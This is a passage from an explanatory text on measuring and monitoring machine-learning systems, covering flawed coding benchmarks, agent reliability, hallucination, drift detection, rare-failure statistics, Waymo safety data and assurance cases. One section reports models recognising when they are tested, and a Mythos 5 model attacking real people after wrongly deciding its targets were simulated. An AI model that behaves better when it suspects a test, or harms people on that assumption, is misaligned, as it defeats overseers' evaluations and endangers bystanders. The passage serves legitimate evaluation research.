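Most published evidence about these models comes from public benchmarks. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each task comes from a resolved problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to fix the problem. To pass, the changed code must pass every one of a set of hidden tests, which check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

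The hidden tests were a weak point because programmers had written them to check one particular repair. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress. By early 2026 the best score was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations.

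OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details that the task didn't require. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which appears nowhere in the task description, so a correct repair that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features that the description omitted. The remaining flawed tasks, 5.1% of the 138, had miscellaneous faults.

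The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4% error rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which is suspicious in itself. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that this parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software.

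*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. To look for it, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description and solution of each task and had it try to get the same information from another model within 15 turns of conversation. A further model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash in this way. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks, and in one case Gemini needed only the task's identification code. The experiment shows that the models had memorised some tasks, but it doesn't measure how much this raised their scores.

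Flawed tests lower scores and memorised solutions raise them, but the two faults don't cancel out, because a model that has memorised the original repair is the most likely to pass a test that accepts only that repair. Near the top of the ranking, a higher score may therefore reflect more exposure to the answers, much as the best scores on RVL-CDIP reflected its wrong labels. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination.

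### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has longer and more realistic tasks. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit. Software first flagged 286 suspicious tasks, then AI agents inspected these by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Separately, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

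The true share may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the software hadn't flagged. Some faults also make a task too easy. The engineers found that the tests for many tasks checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair could pass.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and only those would score 70%. A score of 80.3% must therefore include passes on broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes may be good repairs that happened to satisfy a bad test, and others may be incomplete repairs that passed a weak test, but the two can't be told apart from the score alone.

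One remedy for contamination is to keep questions secret. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* describes a very hard academic test with a private set of questions, which its makers use to check whether models have overfitted to the public ones. OpenAI also recommends protecting published tasks with passwords and with *canary strings*, unusual marker texts that let developers find and remove the tasks from training data. But outsiders have to trust the owner of a private test, because they can't read its tasks next to their solutions, which is how OpenAI found the flaws in both benchmarks.

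### Succeeding every time

A benchmark score usually comes from one attempt at each task. An office that lets an agent pay invoices unattended also needs to know whether the agent would succeed again, including if the request were worded differently. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant, and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline. They divided their four dimensions of reliability into twelve metrics.

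| Dimension | Metrics | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, same mix of actions, same order of actions, same cost | Five runs of each task under identical conditions | Low for all models, and often no better in larger ones |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept after tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Tools that failed 20% of the time, renamed fields, five paraphrases of each task | Most models coped with faults and formats, but many still suffered from rewording |
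| Predictability | Calibration, ranking of successes above failures, Brier score | Agents rated their own confidence after each task | Calibration improved in recent models, but ranking improved only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the violations were | A language model judged the record of each task | Fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

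The formula for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the proportion of attempts in which an agent solves a task. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, and one that solves it half the time scores 0. An agent that solves it only 10% of the time also scores 0.64, because failing 90% of the time is as consistent as succeeding 90% of the time.

Five runs are too few to measure this precisely, and the error tends to raise the agent's score. With a true rate of 50%, the measured score averages 0.2 instead of 0, and it is always above 0 because five runs can't split evenly. With a true rate of 90%, it averages 0.71 instead of 0.64. The effect raises scores for all the models, but most for the inconsistent ones.

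Reliability improved less than accuracy, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The formula partly supports the view that sufficiently capable agents will become reliable anyway. An agent that solves 99% of its tasks must have an average consistency of at least 0.96, because it rarely fails. But at 70% accuracy the minimum is only 0.16, so agents at that level can differ widely in consistency.

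Faulty benchmarks distort these measurements too. An earlier review had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. When they included the faulty tasks, most agents looked less predictable, partly because an agent that confidently gave the right answer counted as overconfident if the answer key was wrong. They also used only one choice of supporting software for each benchmark, and different software might give different results.

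A similar gap exists on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. The weakest model's rate of succeeding at least once in a family was 80 percentage points higher than its rate of succeeding consistently.

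Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. An agent with the same accuracy at each step has the same 61% chance of completing sixteen steps without a mistake.

The exam's error rates are a poor guide to how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the first question in each family was included only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Still, each of the five best models succeeded at least once in every family, which suggests that they mostly had the ability but didn't apply it reliably. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. An office whose agent reads scanned pages should therefore test it on scans, even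 if it does very well on typed text.

### Why models state falsehoods

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a book that doesn't exist. Errors in the training data cause some hallucinations, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model would hallucinate even if every sentence it learned from were true.

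In their argument about training, Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with recognising them. Any language model can be used as a classifier by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a high enough probability. They prove that the model produces false statements at a rate at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small if the model is well calibrated and if each question has far more wrong answers than right ones.

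The classifier can be almost perfect at spelling, because words follow patterns and appear often, but birthdays follow no pattern. Suppose that 20% of the mentions of birthdays in the training text are of people whose birthday appears only once. By a standard statistical result, there is then also about a 20% chance that the next birthday someone asks about is missing from the text. A model that guesses the missing birthdays will be right about once in 365 times, so it will be wrong on roughly 20% of all birthday questions. The text contains no errors to correct, so only adding more facts would help, and no collection contains every fact.

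Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucination is avoidable, since a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Their bound applies to models that imitate their training text, and developers train models further after that stage. They argue that models still guess because developers select them by benchmark scores that reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance.

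They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and scoring a correct answer 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). With *t* = 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the model is 60% confident, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. If it is 80% confident, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Pan and colleagues similarly count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and refers the case to a person.

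The argument about scoring is weaker than the one about training. A public leaderboard doesn't change a model's parameters, and developers can reward abstention in training however leaderboards score it. Recent agents are better calibrated, which suggests that some developers already do something similar. Penalizing wrong answers also works only if the model's confidence distinguishes them from right ones, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. Rabanser and colleagues found that models' ability to make this distinction had not improved on GAIA. The scheme also suits short questions better than a two-page report, which may contain forty true statements and one invented reference.

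### When a model recognises a test

Even a sound, secret test predicts a model's behaviour in real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. It may not if it can distinguish a test from real use, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. Contamination can contribute to this ability. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists memory of well-known benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, among the ways models recognise tests.

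In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models the records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones and asked which were which. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three big developers did better than its predecessors. The models may have been responding partly to style, because every model the researchers checked tended to take conversations written by Claude models for real ones. The researchers adjusted for that effect. Their experiment measures what models can recognise when asked, which may differ from what affects their behaviour unprompted.

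Newer models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one pre-release test, the institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. Anthropic reported that the model raised this suspicion more often than its other recent models, and said this makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

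An agent that breaks rules less often when it classifies a situation as a test can have a much lower violation rate in testing than in use. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of the runs it classifies as tests and in 2% of other runs. If it classifies 96% of test runs as tests, testers will measure a violation rate of about 0.18%. If it classifies only 5% of real runs as tests, the rate in use will be about 1.9%, more than ten times higher. Looking only at the test runs it doesn't classify as tests helps little, because there would be about 40 of them in 1,000, and 40 runs without a violation would show with 95% confidence only that the rate for such runs is at most 7.2%. Testers also can't be sure which runs those are, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its output.

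Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% between two settings.

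Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic suppressed an earlier model's internal signals of test recognition, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases, although the model still did at least as well as its predecessors. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's own analysis linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company did not report whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

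Good behaviour in a test that a model can recognise is weak evidence of how it will behave in use, but bad behaviour is still informative. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

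When the office tests filing, it can avoid much of the problem by mixing labelled pages into the day's post, so that they reach the agent in the same way as everything else. Payments are harder to test like this. A test that the agent couldn't recognise as one would need convincing invoices and a bank account that really pays them, so the agent's mistakes would cost real money.

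## Gathering evidence after release

After release, a model is used on the real population rather than a sample of it, so the office no longer has to argue that its test pages resemble its post. But the post arrives without labels. The office can inspect the pages immediately, pay a clerk to label some of them, or wait for events that reveal the right answers.

### Watching a model in service

Input checks take fewer resources than any other form of monitoring. Ordinary software can reject a blank page or one scanned at the wrong resolution, which reveals broken equipment within minutes.

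A drift test compares recent inputs with a reference set, such as the test pages. For a number like a page's average brightness, the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the share of pages in each set that are darker than a given level, and finds the largest gap between the two shares at any level. With 1,000 pages in each set, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so it sets off an alarm. An office that runs 50 such tests a day will get 2.5 false alarms a day on average when nothing has changed.

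Labeling new data after release measures accuracy directly. Suppose a clerk labels 200 randomly chosen pages a week, which takes 100 minutes at 30 seconds a page, and the office investigates whenever the model got 17 or more wrong. If the error rate is still 5%, the office will investigate in about one week in 42. If the rate has risen to 7%, it will investigate in about one week in four, and if the rate has risen to 10%, in about four weeks out of five. The office can detect smaller changes by pooling several weeks of labels, but it will detect them later.

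Complaints also provide labels, but only a biased sample of them. Suppliers complain when their invoices go unpaid, but nobody reports a leaflet that was sent to the accounts desk by mistake.

Some labels can't be bought because they don't exist yet. A bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it, or that a loan has failed until months after granting it. The first outcomes to arrive can also be unrepresentative. If the bank examines only last year's loans that have already ended, it sees the ones that defaulted or were repaid early, but none that are still running.

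### Alarms without losses, and losses without alarms

The threshold for a drift alarm depends on the number of pages, not on how much the drift reduces accuracy. With 100,000 pages in each set, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold falls to about 0.6 percentage points, so the test can detect a rise in faint pages from 10% to 11% of the post. Yet a model that is right on 95% of clean pages and 70% of faint ones would lose only 0.25 points of accuracy from that rise. The new scanner's greyer pages could produce a much larger measured shift without reducing accuracy.

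Accuracy can also fall without triggering an alarm, as when the Cardiff accounts desk starts treating payment reminders as invoices. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (October 2026), by Leest and colleagues, engineers rely on drift measures because labels arrive late, even though these measures correlate only weakly with actual performance losses.

### Population changes and pipeline faults

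The correlation is weak partly because the same drift can have different causes. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose recorded listening falls. People may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the software that combines the service's databases may have failed to match some users to their listening records and filled in zeros. Active listeners then appear idle in the model's data, but they are no more likely to leave than before.

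Methods for estimating accuracy without labels usually assume one of these causes. Importance weighting assumes that the population changed. A method based on *optimal transport* pairs new records with similar old ones and assumes that only the recorded values changed, so that the old answers still apply. The table shows how far each method's estimate was from the model's true F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

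| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well for the cause it assumes. When both changes occur, both methods do worse than assuming that nothing happened.

The method that Leest and colleagues propose recreates both changes on old records whose answers are known.

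1. Use the pipeline's own logs to find each fault and how often it occurs, such as a failed match for half of the users.
2. Introduce the same fault at the same rate into the old labelled records.
3. Reweight those records to resemble the current population, using only values that the fault has not affected.
4. Run the model on the altered records and score it against the known answers.

Running the test again with one fault removed estimates how much the engineers would gain by repairing it.

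The researchers tested this method on twelve public data sets and three further prediction tasks, with faults they had added. When the fault was missing values, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points on the twelve data sets, compared with 2.6 for importance weighting and 3.4 for assuming no change. On the streaming task, the errors were 3.0, 4.9 and 13.5 points respectively. The method was usually the most accurate, but assuming no change was slightly better for estimating the F1 score of a loan-default model with missing values.

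In a twelve-week simulation of the streaming service, where labels arrived after 37 days, the size of a fault was a poor guide to its harm. In week 6, user profiles failed to match for a substantial share of subscribers, but fixing this would have helped little, and a faulty conversion of payment methods was doing more damage. In week 12, updating old listening records would have lowered the F1 score.

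The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8. The drop occurred even without the added faults and coincided with a near doubling of the share of subscribers who left. The researchers did not establish its cause. Their main experiments also assume that engineers have correctly identified every fault, which may not be possible in real incidents. The estimates can help engineers decide what to repair while they wait for labels, but an office still needs the clerk's 200 pages to know its error rate.

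### When a warning prevents the event

Monitoring gets harder when people act on the predictions, because their actions change the outcomes that later become labels. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. The model then partly determines the population to which its error rate applies.

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would develop a dangerous infection if nobody intervened. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Staff treat all 200, and the treatment prevents 60 of the 80 infections.

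| | Nobody acts on the alarms | Staff treat the 200 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Infections among the 200 with an alarm | 80 | 20 |
| Infections among the other 800 | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
| True alarms (PPV) | 40% | 10% |

The model has helped prevent 60 infections, but its scores on the usual measures have become much worse. A hospital that monitors only these measures might switch it off.

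Retraining on the new records can do more harm. If the treatment prevented 95% of the infections, only 4 of the 200 patients with an alarm would fall ill, or 2%, compared with 2.5% of the others. A model fitted to those records, without information about the treatment, would predict a below-average risk for patients who resemble the 200. Once the hospital installed it, those patients would get no alarm and no treatment, and the infections would return. Repeated retraining can alternate between models that flag these patients and models that miss them. It can also settle on a model that fits the data its own use produces but may not prevent the most infections.

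Acting on a model's predictions can also make them look right. If the police patrol the streets where a model predicts crime, they will record more arrests there. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it, so its later training data contain only the people its model approved. Clerks may correct only the filing errors they notice, and the rest become training labels. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* mentions this last risk as a reason to avoid unnecessary updates, since errors can accumulate when a detector learns from its own mistakes.

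More data of the same kind will not correct these errors. Before release, a hospital can run the model without showing anyone its scores, which lets it measure the predictions before they can influence treatment. After release, it can record who received treatment and why, or turn the alarms on in randomly chosen wards and compare infections between wards. The comparison shows whether the alarms help, which matters most to the hospital, but some patients have to go without them. A bank can similarly approve a small random share of the loans it would have refused to learn which are repaid, and accept the losses on those that are not.

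### Failures too rare to test for

For failures that are serious but very rare, the main problem is getting enough experience. The bound for a test without errors applies here too, so showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most *p* takes about 3/*p* independent trials without a failure. A system that fails at rate *p* has only about a 5% chance, (1 − *p*)^*n*, of completing *n* = 3/*p* trials without failing.

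*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for systems on civil airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Demonstrating that a system meets the requirement takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is 342,000 years on one aircraft, or 342 years on 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

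Assessing driving safety takes less operating experience because people crash more often. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars are as dangerous as human drivers, measuring their death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles and 96 deaths.

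Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by extrapolating. They would test a program, fix each fault as it appeared, and use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict the final version's reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied this method to a program whose failure rate had fallen below one in a thousand inputs after six fixes. The trend implied that reaching a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight would require 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

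Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In one command-and-control system, raising the average time between failures less than fourfold took nearly twelve times as much testing.

Another proposal was to have several separately written programs vote. If two programs fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that no practical experiment can confirm independence at such low rates. The objection applies at least as strongly to machine learning, where networks trained on the same data often make the same mistakes.

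They allow one exception, for a system that receives one input a day. In theory, it can be tested with a lifetime of inputs very quickly, and their formula then gives 1.3 years instead of over a million. But the test inputs must represent real ones, and someone must know the right output for each.

### Can prior evidence shorten the test?

The 3/*p* rule takes no account of what engineers know before the test begins. A Bayesian analysis does. Suppose design reviews and proofs justify 90% confidence that a program can never fail in a certain way, and engineers believe that if it can, it will do so about once per million hours. After *T* hours without a failure, the probability that the program is faulty is

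0.1·exp(−*T*/1,000,000) / [0.9 + 0.1·exp(−*T*/1,000,000)].

This drops to 5% after about 750,000 hours, which a fleet of 1,000 could complete in a month. That is far less than 3 billion hours, mostly because of the assumption about how often a faulty program would fail. If it would fail once per 100 million hours, the test would take 75 million hours.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining different kinds of evidence allows stronger claims, but judge the improvement too small to solve the problem. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) adds that expensive analyses that find accidents as improbable as required "are so often wrong". If one in five of these analyses were wrong, such an analysis could hardly justify 90% confidence by itself. The argument also suits small conventional programs better than learned models, because few developers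 could claim a 90% chance that their image classifier never makes a serious mistake.

### Waymo's driving record

The robotaxi company Waymo has now driven about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

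The figures for human drivers come from police reports and traffic estimates for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be roughly three quarters.

| Area | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction |
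|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human crash rate varies between cities far more than Waymo's, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on which human rate is used for comparison. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that human crash rates are hard to determine and that companies have an incentive to choose one that makes their cars look safer. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human drives an older car, often without automatic emergency braking. Waymo partly answers this objection by citing a study of insurance claims, which found that over 25 million miles its cars had 90% fewer injury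 claims than recent models driven by people.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison using 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds, although in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than people did. The two analyses agree closely on injuries, so there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets.

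The evidence about deaths is much weaker, and Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to compare them separately. The failure-free formula doesn't apply because there has been a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and another vehicle then hit him. Even if that were the only death, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to support a claim that its death rate, counted regardless of fault, is below the human one.

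### The freeway suspension

The 82% figure also excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides because its cars had trouble with construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Freeway rides resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. California barred the cars from its freeways on November 11. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere, as Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

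These failures caused no injuries or collisions, so a count of crashes would have missed them. Federal records for Phoenix likewise listed no incident involving freeway construction, although Waymo had paused rides there because of that problem. Monitoring for rare accidents therefore has to include the more frequent events that precede them, such as a car entering a closed lane.

The three cars that entered the same closure also show a weakness in counting miles as evidence. The 3/*p* rule assumes independent trials, but every car in a fleet may run the same software and make the same mistake in the same place. A million miles on familiar streets add little evidence about a type of closure that none of the cars has encountered.

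### What an update does to the evidence

All these calculations apply to a fixed system, but companies keep changing theirs. Koopman points out that every software update or change in the surroundings may invalidate earlier experience. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse that fault could be. They see no way to regain confidence except through long use in which the fix causes no failure. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the November failures came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May.

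Waymo's analysis pools the miles driven by all its software versions. The company argues that most of those miles are recent and that splitting them by version would make the statistics less precise. It tests each new version separately before release.

Gathering the evidence again for a new version takes longer when the failure is rarer. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, or about 3.8 million a week. At their average rates, they would have two or three injury crashes a week, compared with about 14 for human drivers over the same distance. One week is therefore usually enough to show that a new version still injures fewer people than human drivers do. Showing that it kills no more people than human drivers do would take about 72 weeks without a death, and the company is unlikely to leave its software unchanged for that long.

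Some evidence can carry over if the new version behaves almost identically to the old one. The new model's error rate can exceed the old one's by no more than the share of cases on which they disagree, which can be measured without labels. Suppose the office's test showed an error rate of at most 6.3%, and a retrained model gives a different answer on 50 of 10,000 recent pages drawn from the same population. The new error rate is then at most about 6.9%, with at least 90% confidence, because the bounds on the old error rate and on the disagreement rate may each be wrong 5% of the time. The office can keep its claim of 7% at that lower confidence without labelling more pages.

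This is harder for a car because its decisions affect what it encounters next, so a replay of recorded drives stops being realistic once the two versions disagree. Comparing versions also doesn't help when the limit is one failure per billion hours. To use the old version's record as evidence that the new one meets that limit, engineers would have to show that the two disagree less than once in a billion hours, which takes as long as testing the new version from the start.

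## Presenting the evidence for approval

A company that has checked its data, tested its model and planned how to monitor it may still need approval from others who did none of that work, such as a hospital, a regulator or a bank's risk department. It can present its evidence to them as an assurance case, which divides one claim about the model into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. Unlike a folder of test reports, this shows what each result is supposed to prove, so a reader can find the weakest step and dispute it.

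### The York method

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method from the University of York for building such a case. For example, suppose a company has built a classifier that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays from emergency departments. When it finds one, it moves the X-ray to the front of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist still reads every X-ray.

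1. **Scoping.** The company works out how the model could contribute to harm. A patient whose collapsed lung it misses may wait hours for treatment. The radiologist's later reading limits the harm, unless radiologists start to take less care over X-rays without a flag.
2. **Requirements.** It turns the safety need into figures that a test can check, including some for unusual inputs, such as images rotated by up to 15 degrees.
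3. **Data.** It specifies which data would be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate enough, collects them, and records every decision and remaining gap.
4. **Learning.** It trains several candidate models, chooses one and logs the reasons.
5. **Verification.** It tests the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen.
6. **Deployment.** It installs the model in the hospital's systems and tests the combination.

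The top claim might be that, in adult emergency patients at a group of twelve hospitals, the classifier flags at least 90% of untreated collapsed lungs and raises a false alarm on at most 5% of X-rays without one. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The data suit the task | 120,000 X-rays from eight of the hospitals and all three scanner types; two specialists labelled each one and discussed disagreements | X-rays show every collapse that matters (a CT scan can reveal small ones that both specialists missed) |
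| The model responds to the lung itself | Erasing chest drains from the images changes few answers; ten copies with different random seeds behave alike | No other shortcut exists that nobody tested |
| The model meets both targets | At the other four hospitals it found 376 of 400 untreated collapses and raised false alarms on 1,782 of 39,600 X-rays without one | Patients and scanners stay as they were during the test |
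| The hospitals will notice a decline | Staff compare flags with radiologists' reports every month and switch the model off below a set limit | Radiologists reach their conclusions independently of the flags |

The test gives exact binomial upper bounds of 8.3% on the miss rate and 4.7% on the false-alarm rate, each with 95% confidence.

In AMLAS, the test results directly support the claim that the model meets its requirements, and the arguments about data and training give further reasons for confidence in that claim. Hawkins and colleagues state that data alone can't guarantee that a model will meet its safety requirements, only make it possible to build one that does. A company therefore can't use excellent data records to make its case if the model has failed its test.

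The method also requires a separate team to collect the verification data and hide them from the developers. The team's aim is to make the model fail, so the data should include difficult combinations that are rare in ordinary records. The company also needs a random sample to estimate the error rate in normal use.

The process takes considerable work. It produces 34 separate pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

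### Writing down the doubts

Critics object that assurance cases invite *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The author begins with the conclusion that the system is safe, usually has a financial reason to reach it, and then looks for material to support it. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review later found that the people responsible for its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

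Defenders reply that authors should write down *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, and then look for evidence that each one is true. Suppose an early version of the X-ray classifier found 560 of 600 collapsed lungs, or 93%, which looks like a pass. An engineer writes down the doubt that the model may be recognising chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The team splits the results and finds that the model detected 396 of the 400 cases with a drain but only 164 of the 200 without one, or 82%. The alarm is useful only for patients without a drain, so the company retrains the model on more X-rays from before treatment and restricts its claim to untreated patients. It then tests the model on new untreated patients, and those results are the figures in the table.

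Some doubts will remain. A test on 40,000 X-rays can't rule out a failure that happens once in a million, and a formal proof helps only with inputs that engineers can define mathematically. The case should list these doubts as open and give the reason for accepting them. It should also state what happens if an assumption fails. Mukundan and colleagues propose a similar document, a "Validity Case", in which an institution commits to collecting more evidence, narrowing the permitted use, withdrawing the claim or reconsidering past decisions.

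A list of defeaters contains only the doubts that somebody thought of, and a team can fill it with ones that are easy to dismiss. The reviewer therefore matters as much as the format. US bank regulators use the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed.

### What four authorities ask for

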